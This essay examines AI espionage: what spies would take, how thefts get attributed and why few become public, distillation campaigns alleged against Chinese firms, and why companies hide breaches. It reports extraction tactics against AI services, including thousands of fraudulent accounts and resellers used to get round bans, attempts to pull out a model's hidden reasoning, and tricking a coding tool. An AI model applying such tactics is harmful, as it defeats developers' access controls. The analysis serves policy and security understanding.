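# Gaps in the public record of AI espionage and the problem of attribution

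## How a theft becomes a public case

AI espionage is the secret taking of an AI developer's models, methods or designs for a government. States have strong reasons to attempt it, but the public record contains few thefts, and even fewer that anyone has shown a government ordered. The public record here means everything an outsider can read about such cases, including company disclosures, official statements, court files, security firms' reports and journalism. Such thefts may be rare, or they may be common and mostly stay secret. To judge which is more likely, we need to know what a spy would want, how the spy would get it, and what has to happen before a theft becomes public.

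### What a spy would take, and how

The most complete theft is of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, explained the attraction by comparing costs: training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its internal layout, but may be able to infer that from the weights.

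Algorithmic insights are the unpublished methods and know-how that developers use to train and improve AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

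Designs for the chips used to train and run models are another target. US prosecutors accused the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of taking files about the company's AI chips. Training data is less consistently worth stealing, because developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, and a spy could do the same.

Thieves reach these assets mainly through intrusion, in which an outsider breaks into the company's computers, or insider theft, in which somebody with legitimate access copies material or passes it on. The better route depends partly on the size of the material. Weights run to terabytes, so RAND considered unauthorised copying comparatively easy to monitor. An important training idea may fit into a few sentences, and participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought one could leak through an overheard phone call or a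 chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights, and the experts rated the human ones as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from the weakest to the most capable, though they were judging what attackers could do and did not count actual thefts.

### Espionage, attribution and direction

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its holder wants to protect, usually by or for a government. Attribution is the judgment about who carried out an intrusion or theft, and for whom. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin divides this judgment into three questions: which machine was involved, which person was at the keyboard, and which party is ultimately responsible.

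Lin's invented example shows how much the answers can differ. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. George belongs to a Russian crime group. Its head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about activity at the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking. Technical traces may lead investigators to Arkansas and then to Greece, and other clues may identify George. Technical traces cannot settle whether Russia is responsible, because that depends on what counts as responsibility.

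The narrow answer is state direction, meaning that a government orders the theft or assigns someone to carry it out. Lin adapts a scale from the security analyst Jason Healey that runs from states that prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, through states that tolerate, encourage, or direct it, to states that conduct it with their own staff. The dinner in the example might amount to encouragement, but it was not an order. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) sets out a related legal category, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

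American criminal law treats trade secret theft and economic espionage as separate crimes. Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) means stealing confidential business information, and it needs no link to a foreign state. The U.S. Code (2011) defines a trade secret to include methods, designs and technical information of almost any kind, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy has economic value. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A company can be a foreign instrumentality if a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it.

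A theft can benefit a foreign government that did not direct it. *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, comes with a comment recommending its use where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. But the jury does not have to find such sponsorship. On the statute's wording, an engineer who copies files knowing that a state-owned firm will profit can commit economic espionage even if no official asked for it. If the charge is attempt or conspiracy, prosecutors need not show that the files held a real trade secret, only that the accused reasonably believed they did, so a conviction may leave open whether anything valuable changed hands.

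### Confidence and proof

Intelligence agencies and courts use different tests to decide who did what. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook of ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support that judgment, and analysts usually label it low, moderate or high.

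The labels are less exact than they look. In a 2019 paper that the government released five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) complained that the rulebook had never defined confidence levels and that agencies disagreed on the criteria. The paper also showed that the scales for likelihood and confidence cannot be wholly separate. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and have low confidence in that judgment.

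An agency can publicly favour a conclusion in which it has little confidence. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin for COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence (Fortune, 2025). Even high-confidence judgments may be wrong, as the security firm Sophos warns in its own version of the confidence scale. Readers of an official accusation often cannot tell how confident the accuser is. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments state a confidence level in only a few instances.

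To convict a particular defendant, prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, using evidence the court will admit. An indictment, the formal accusation, requires only probable cause. But according to a review of recent US cases in the Italian outlet Formiche, the Justice Department tells prosecutors not to seek charges they cannot reasonably expect to prove at trial. Civil suits generally have a lower standard of proof than criminal trials, the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

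Suppose an agency intercepts a foreign officer's order to an engineer to copy a model's weights. A source inside the officer's ministry confirms that the order was delivered, and the company's logs show a huge transfer from the engineer's account that week. Analysts could hold with high confidence that the state directed the theft. But prosecutors may be unable to use the intercept or the source without exposing them, which would leave only a log that identifies an account. The defence could then suggest that a colleague used the engineer's password, which may be enough for reasonable doubt. Prosecutors who foresee this will not bring the case.

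A jury can also convict an engineer of trade secret theft based on logs and a false statement to the employer, even when analysts don't know whether a government was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* notes that prosecutors can often charge the same conduct as computer fraud or wire fraud. A reader who searches only for espionage charges will miss those cases.

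### The chain from theft to publication

Between a theft and a reader stand several steps, and a case can drop out at any of them.

1. The theft happens.

2. Somebody detects it. Lin observes that no investigation starts without a clue, and copying leaves the original where it was.

3. Somebody recognises it as theft. A bulk download by an engineer who is about to resign may look like a backup.

4. The victim reports it to the authorities. A company that prefers to handle the matter privately can stop the case here.

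5. Investigators attribute it, at least to a person or group and perhaps to a state.

6. Somebody publishes it: a government, a prosecutor, the company, a security firm or a journalist.

If N is the true number of thefts, the expected number of public cases is

N × P(detected) × P(recognised | detected) × P(reported | recognised) × P(attributed | reported) × P(published | attributed)

where P means probability and the upright bar means "given that the case has got this far". Take 100 thefts and let half survive each of the five steps after the theft itself. These figures are invented. Fifty thefts come to light, 25 of those look like theft to the people who find them, 12.5 reach the authorities, 6.25 get a culprit, and about 3 become public. No single step in this example involves a cover-up or gross incompetence. Losses that look moderate one at a time still remove 97 cases in 100.

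The attribution rate has to be calculated among detected thefts, because the features that make a theft easy to notice often make it easy to attribute. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all thefts are crude and half are skilled. Victims detect 80 percent of the crude thefts and 20 percent of the skilled ones. Investigators then name a culprit in 75 percent of the detected crude thefts and 25 percent of the detected skilled ones. The attribution rate among all detected thefts is 65 percent, higher than the 50 percent average of the two rates, because most detected thefts are crude. Selection bias also makes the attributed cases a poor sample of all thefts. Crude thefts are half of the total but 92 percent of those attributed.

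Real cases do not always follow these steps in order. A journalist's source may reveal a theft that the company never reported, and a security firm may name a hacking group before any government does. Some losses become public with almost none of these steps. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's leak of 2023 and Mistral's of 2024. Outsiders can see that a model has leaked when it appears on the open internet, but not when the copy is on an intelligence service's server.

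Expert testimony suggests that some real attacks never become public. When RAND compiled methods of stealing model weights, it looked for evidence that attackers had used each one successfully against some digital system. For a small number of advanced methods, it found no public evidence and relied on several experts who testified that states had used them. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and it does not concern thefts from AI companies in particular.

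### The undercount argument

The case for thinking that the public record understates AI espionage rests on four premises:

1. States want these assets.

2. Some of their attempts succeed.

3. Each step from theft to publication loses some cases.

4. Few cases enter the record wrongly.

Therefore more thefts have happened than the public record contains.

The first premise is easy to accept, but a motive doesn't prove that a theft occurred, so it mainly makes the second premise plausible. The argument depends heavily on the second, because if no attempt has succeeded, there are no successful thefts missing from the public record. The third is close to certain, because it is false only if every victim notices, understands and reports every theft and every investigation ends in a published name. Together the premises support the claim that there have been more thefts than the public record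 shows. They don't support the claim that there have been ten times more, though people who accept the argument often conclude that too.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because investigators may blame a state for a private theft. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that a state is likely to have backed an attack in a much narrower set of conditions than people commonly assume, and proposes a way to correct for false positives. Even a low error rate can distort the record if private thefts greatly outnumber state ones. If we add 1,000 private thefts to the 100 state thefts in the first invented example, and the same shares are detected, recognized and reported, investigators have 12.5 state cases and 125 private ones. They correctly attribute half of the state cases and wrongly blame a state for 4 percent of the private ones. After publication, the record holds about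 3 genuine state cases and 2.5 false ones.

The published record in that example is still an undercount, with fewer than 6 cases for 100 real thefts. But estimates of the real number based on the published total would be wrong. Somebody who knew the true survival rate of 3 in 100 and scaled up the published total would get 180 state thefts, not 100.

One break-in can appear in a company's notice, in an indictment, and in a security firm's report under the firm's own name for the hackers, and a careless compiler will count it three times. The total also grows, with no new thefts, when a compiler goes from counting only thefts that a government directed to including those it tolerated or profited from. There is no agreed procedure for removing wrong entries. ORF America (2023) notes that accused states tend to reject attributions and that no shared standard of evidence exists for settling the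 dispute. After NATO blamed China for the Hafnium intrusions, China's foreign ministry replied that the published technical details "do not constitute a complete chain of evidence".

If no state theft of a frontier model's weights has been made public, the spies may be good or there may have been no thefts. How strongly the silence counts against thefts depends on the survival rate, meaning the share of thefts that become public cases. If that rate is about 3 in 100 and each theft's fate is independent of the others, ten thefts would leave no public case about 73 percent of the time, so the silence would be only weak evidence against them. A hundred thefts would leave none only about 4 percent of the time. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, even a hundred thefts would leave none about 90 percent of the time. Anyone free to choose the rate can therefore defend any number of thefts, and inferring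 a low rate from the missing cases is circular. The rate has to come from other evidence, such as thefts that came to light late or by accident.

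## Published research, hiring and distillation: what is not clearly espionage

To estimate how many thefts stay hidden, one must first decide what counts as theft. An engineer in Beijing who reads a Google paper and a spy who copies Google's model weights both learn something from an American AI company. Many cases fall between these two, and writers disagree about which are espionage. Four questions help sort them.

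| Case | Did the collector have permission? | Was the information secret? | Was there deception? | Was a state involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and open code | Yes | No | No | Not necessarily |
| State-run collection of open literature | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes, the state runs it |
| Hiring a rival's researcher | Yes | Some of what the researcher knows | Not usually | Possibly |
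| Asking an employee about unpublished work | No, unless the employer allows the answer | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly |
| Distillation in breach of terms of use | Disputed | Mostly not | Often, through false accounts | US agencies allege knowledge |
| Copying weights from a server | No | Yes | Often | Needs separate proof |

The most important questions in identifying espionage are whether the information was secret and whether a state was involved. Forbidden access and deception suggest that the owner wanted to withhold something, but they don't establish state involvement, because a private competitor can use both.

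### Reading, hiring and asking

Researchers publish papers and code so that others can use them, and a foreign reader takes nothing that anyone was protecting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese state system for monitoring foreign science that rests on statutes dating to 1958 and employs some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system supported China's development of nuclear weapons. But public papers are still public however many people read them, and CSET recommends that the United States build a national centre for similar work.

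The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information", which can mislead outsiders. An institute with "intelligence" in its translated name may do the kind of work a research library does.

Open collection is harder to assess because it is used alongside other methods. CSET (2019) describes a wider programme that includes literature monitoring, visits by foreign experts, technology purchases, company acquisitions and outright theft. William Hannas of CSET called the gathering of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of the effort. An organisation's place in this system is therefore weak evidence that it stole any particular item.

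Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, noted that algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. The law generally lets engineers take skill and experience to a new employer, but not trade secrets. In practice the two are hard to separate. An engineer who remembers that an expensive training method failed can save the new employer months of work without copying a file. If a government pays for the move, that shows state involvement, but it does not prove that the engineer handed over a secret.

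Asking an employee for information the employer has not published is much closer to espionage. Suppose a caller poses as a recruiter and asks an engineer how the team solved a training problem. The engineer has no right to answer, and US trade secret law applies to people who obtain secrets by deception. If the caller works for an intelligence service, this is traditional espionage. The call may leave no trace beyond a phone log entry, and the engineer may never learn who was calling.

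### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Originally, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Commercial services seldom reveal these probabilities, so a distiller today usually sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce similar text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three further uses of the teacher: having it write out its reasoning step by step, clean other training data and grade the student's attempts.

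Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but the distiller still has to build and train a separate model. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy of it and can skip that work.

### What the companies reported in 2026

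Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes frequent extraction attempts by companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. GTIG saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage", a term for spying by businesses that does not imply government involvement.

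Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one Anthropic banned.

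Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, citing internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence about which companies were responsible, because Anthropic's own servers handled the requests and recorded how they arrived. But Anthropic's post summarises the logs without reproducing them, and the company used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

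Later in the year, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which described increasingly sophisticated ways of training models on the outputs of American models (republished in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Some of the evidence for distillation therefore comes from Chinese organisations' own documents.

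How much the distillers gained is unclear. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek reportedly used in one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that even a three-way split would give each company orders of magnitude more. An equal split gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times as much. But DeepSeek had only about 1 percent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, it took roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than it used in that one stage of R1's training. It may have taken more from other companies' models, or from Claude through accounts that Anthropic missed.

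### Why the legal status is disputed

Anthropic complained of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. A breach of contract is not necessarily theft, and Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the laws against theft fit distillation badly. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation does not copy, and protects AI outputs only if a human contributed enough to them. Patent law covers inventions that a distiller does not need to reproduce. Trade secret law requires secrecy, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from the model.

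The best argument for treating distillation as trade secret theft is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. An American appeals court let a similar claim go ahead in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where the defendant had allegedly scraped huge numbers of life insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, so Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling applies to distillation. Toner, however, told the Senate that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

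How to classify distillation depends largely on whether distillers obtain the reasoning that companies hide from users. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, saw no evidence that they had, but accepted that it would change the case. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It said DeepSeek instead asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces new text and need not reveal the hidden original. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

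The false accounts are a stronger basis for prosecution than the distillation itself. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for a conviction under the main US computer crime law, but getting around a block might be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. On this view, a distiller who opens a new account under a false name after a ban may be committing a crime, while one who uses an account in their own name is probably only breaking a contract. Lambert (2026) made a related complaint that AI companies say "distillation", the name of a general training technique, when they are really objecting to people jailbreaking their services.

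Competitors outside China distil too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. CNAS avoids counting such cases by defining "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. That may be a sensible definition for export policy, but it substitutes a company's nationality for the evidence of state involvement that an espionage case would rely on.

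### The advisory of September 2026

The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The three US agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

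- DeepSeek allegedly distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3.
- Moonshot AI allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2.
- Alibaba allegedly distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' programming and customer service skills.
- MiniMax allegedly took reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.
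- StepFun allegedly used Claude and GPT models for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, as Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarised the charge.

GPT-oss-20b is an odd item on Moonshot's list because OpenAI released the model for anyone to download, under a licence that permits very broad use. Nobody needs a false account to train on its outputs, and doing so breaks no regional restriction.

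#### What "awareness" means

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not allege in this phrase that the government ordered, paid for or encouraged the campaigns, only that it likely knew about them. If "likely" has its usual meaning in US intelligence reports, the agencies put the chance that the government knew at 55 to 80 percent, though the sentence gives no confidence level for that judgment.

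The claim is also of little use without the date when officials learned of the campaigns. Anthropic publicly accused three of the six companies in February, so by September any Chinese official who followed the news could have known about the campaigns. If officials knew in late 2024, before the public reports, that would suggest a closer relationship between the companies and the state.

CNAS saw a hint of coordination in the similar methods of the three companies that Anthropic named. A simpler explanation is that, by Anthropic's account, the companies bought access through commercial resellers. If customers use the same sort of reseller, their activity would look similar whether or not a ministry had directed them.

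#### Dates that do not fit

The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models were not public until after both releases.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | First R1 or V3 version to follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
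| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, within days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which were never the names of OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1.

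Later versions of R1 and V3 explain much of this. DeepSeek kept the names when it updated the models, as with R1-0528, which the US standards agency NIST has tested. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem and a similar explanation. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, but M2.1 followed in December. The agencies seem to use one name for a family of models.

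Later versions do not fit the dates, though. August is late for "mid-2025", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. The agencies may have had a longer list of models that DeepSeek used through late 2025 and put the wrong end date on it. Such a drafting error would not make the underlying allegation false.

But the error affects one of the advisory's most prominent claims, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were available in time to contribute to V3. The DeepSeek entry does not identify the accounts or logs behind the list, so a reader cannot tell how much DeepSeek took from those models before December 2024.

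#### China's reply

Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. Writing in state media, Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence, and repeated the ministry's earlier claim that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, release models under licences that allow distillation, which weakens the comparison. In these reports, neither ministry addressed the false accounts.

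### How the count changes

Toner's testimony gives three examples of stolen AI secrets: a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages, Linwei Ding's theft of files from Google, and a 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. They are a convenient starting point for a count but not a complete list.

| What counts as a case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Thefts that a government ordered, on Toner's account | 0 |
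| Thefts of secret material by anyone | 3 |
| The same, plus distillation by the six companies in the advisory | 9 |
| The same, plus Anthropic's four accusations as separate cases | 13 |
| The nine, plus the distillation that Musk admitted | 10 |

The total of 13 wrongly counts four companies twice, because all four that Anthropic accused are also in the advisory. Adding distillation also changes who appears to be responsible. A Chinese national or company is the named culprit in one of the three thefts, but in seven of the nine cases once the six companies are included. If hiring and open collection were counted too, they would far outnumber the other cases, since every researcher who changes jobs and every analyst who reads a foreign journal could be a case.

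Distillation is best counted separately from espionage, as unauthorised commercial extraction, unless there is evidence that a government directed it or that the distiller obtained something secret. Compilers do not always make this distinction. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, labels distillation as model theft and groups it with Anthropic's accidental publication of 500,000 lines of its own source code.

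Headlines can attribute a company's conduct to a state. In April 2026, a White House memo accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of distillation, and the Washington Examiner reported it under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). After the September advisory, Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) named "China" in the headline but "China-based AI companies" in the summary. Someone compiling cases from the headlines would record six state operations where the agencies had alleged only that a government probably knew.

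## Why companies do not disclose breaches

AI companies speak more freely about distillation than about break-ins. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, it complained that rivals had abused a service it sells, but a company that announces a break-in has to admit it failed to protect something. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, one of the three thefts on Toner's list, stayed secret for more than a year.

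### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to the New York Times, whose article also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so any loss was of algorithmic insights rather than model weights.

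OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). The two sources said the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency because they did not think the breach endangered national security, since they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state.

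The first reason matches the purpose of data breach laws, which is to warn people whose personal details have leaked. It does not show whether the design details were valuable.

The second reason is weaker, because it rests on the victim's own attribution. OpenAI could examine its own logs, but an intelligence agency might have recognised the hacker's servers from other intrusions or known who was paying for the work. A company would probably find "no known ties" whether the hacker was a hobbyist or a contractor whose client it couldn't see. OpenAI may well have been right about this hacker, and the Times reported no evidence of a state link. But because the executives decided this before reporting anything, nobody with better information had a chance to correct them.

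The story came out through a dispute with a former employee. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. He alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the Times published the details in July 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI told employees at the all-hands meeting. A breach known only to a few people in a security team could stay secret much longer.

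### What a company saves by staying silent

A company that discloses a breach may lose customers, attract regulators and give plaintiffs an admission to quote in court. It may also lose market value, which is the easiest of these effects to measure. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They estimated that managers disclose once investors already put the likelihood of an attack at about 40 percent.

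The two groups contain different attacks, so these figures do not prove that disclosure limits the loss. Some of the larger fall probably reflects worse damage, and some may be a penalty for the concealment. Even taken at face value, the figures can give a manager who cares only about the share price a reason to stay quiet. If disclosure lowers the price by 0.7 percent and exposure lowers it by 3.6 percent, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below about 19 percent. For a severe attack whose disclosure would lower the price by 2 percent, the threshold rises to about 56 percent. The chance of exposure may be far below either threshold when a spy quietly copies a model.

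The study's data do not include attacks that companies withheld and nobody ever uncovered, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of all attacks that companies report.

For its 2023 Cybersecurity Assessment, the security firm Bitdefender surveyed more than 400 IT and security professionals at large companies in the US and Europe. About 42 percent said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and about 30 percent said they had kept one confidential. Bitdefender sells security products. The survey also counts people rather than breaches, so someone who hid one incident and reported twenty gives the same answer as someone who hid all twenty-one. The results are decent evidence that concealment is common, but they can't be used to estimate the share of breaches that companies report, which is one step in the chain from theft to publication.

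Trade secret law gives companies another reason to stay quiet, because a company can lose its protection if its safeguards look weak. Suppose an AI developer announces that an intruder got in with a password that an engineer had left in public code. If the developer later sues a rival for using the stolen training method, the rival's lawyers could quote the announcement as evidence of careless security. The law requires only reasonable precautions, so one lapse would not necessarily defeat the claim, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the company to say as little as possible. Describing the stolen method in any detail could also destroy whatever secrecy it had left.

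Disclosure can help the intruder too. After an announcement, an intruder who is still inside the network knows to erase traces or switch to another way in. The announcement may also reveal which of the copied files are valuable.

A breached company often doesn't know what it has lost. Its logs may record that someone opened a folder but not whether they copied the contents, or the company may have deleted the relevant logs months before anyone looked. It can then honestly say "We have no evidence that weights left our systems" even if they were stolen.

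### Google and the other victims of Aurora

The best-known corporate disclosure of an intrusion from China is Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack "originating from China" in which the attackers stole some of its intellectual property. Google's investigators found that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. The investigators believed a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers had apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. The security firm McAfee later named the campaign Operation Aurora.

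Google called its disclosure an "unusual step" and justified it by citing the implications for security and human rights, and a wider debate about freedom of speech. In the same post, it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results and might have to close its offices in China. Most companies with business in China would fear angering Beijing, but Google had already decided to risk that business. Google did not accuse the Chinese government of the attack, and Villeneuve (2010) noted the next day in *Google’s New Approach* that the government's role was unclear.

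Google was notifying the other targets privately and did not name them. Adobe acknowledged an attack the same day, and a few others commented in the following weeks, but most have never identified themselves publicly. Some may have had no breach to disclose, since an attacker can target a company without getting in. Morgan Stanley was named only in 2011, after hackers published emails from the security firm HBGary that described the bank as a victim.

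Even Google's account left things out. It didn't say which intellectual property the attackers took. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing US officials, that the attackers had also reached a database of court surveillance orders. That database could have shown Chinese intelligence which of its agents the US was watching.

Other companies have disclosed incidents for similar reasons, partly from principle and partly from self-interest. When Anthropic published a long report in 2026 on people misusing Claude, it cited "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", according to the Florida broadcaster WDBO. Disclosure can also improve a company's standing with officials and customers, warn other targets and support a policy the company already favours, as Anthropic's distillation findings supported chip export controls. But these motives are strongest when the company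 looks like the defender, and weakest when its most valuable asset has been stolen through a hole in its own security.

### Whether the law would require a report

Suppose that in February 2027 an intruder copies a frontier model's weights from an American developer. Nobody is hurt, the intruder takes no personal data, and the developer discovers the copying a month later. Six sets of rules might apply.

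| Rule | Is a report due? | To whom? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC incident rule | If the developer is listed and judges the theft material | The SEC, in a public filing | Yes, possibly after a delay |
| State data breach laws | No | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | No | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | – | – |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer signed it | The EU's AI Office | No |
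| US critical infrastructure rule, as proposed | Probably | CISA | Only in anonymous totals |

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted its rule in 2023. A listed company must file a notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The deadline does not run from the discovery of the incident, but the company may not unreasonably delay the decision. Google's parent could argue that one stolen model, which it will replace within months, hardly matters to a business that earns most of its money from advertising. A listed company that sold little besides access to its models would find that harder to argue.

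The Attorney General can postpone the notice if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then 30 more, then another 60 in extraordinary circumstances, after which the SEC must approve any extension. Suspected state theft of frontier model weights is an obvious candidate for a delay. But the provision only delays the notice, so a material theft should eventually become public. Some companies file even when they doubt that an incident is material. In January 2024, Microsoft told investors that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' emails and that the attack had not materially affected its operations.

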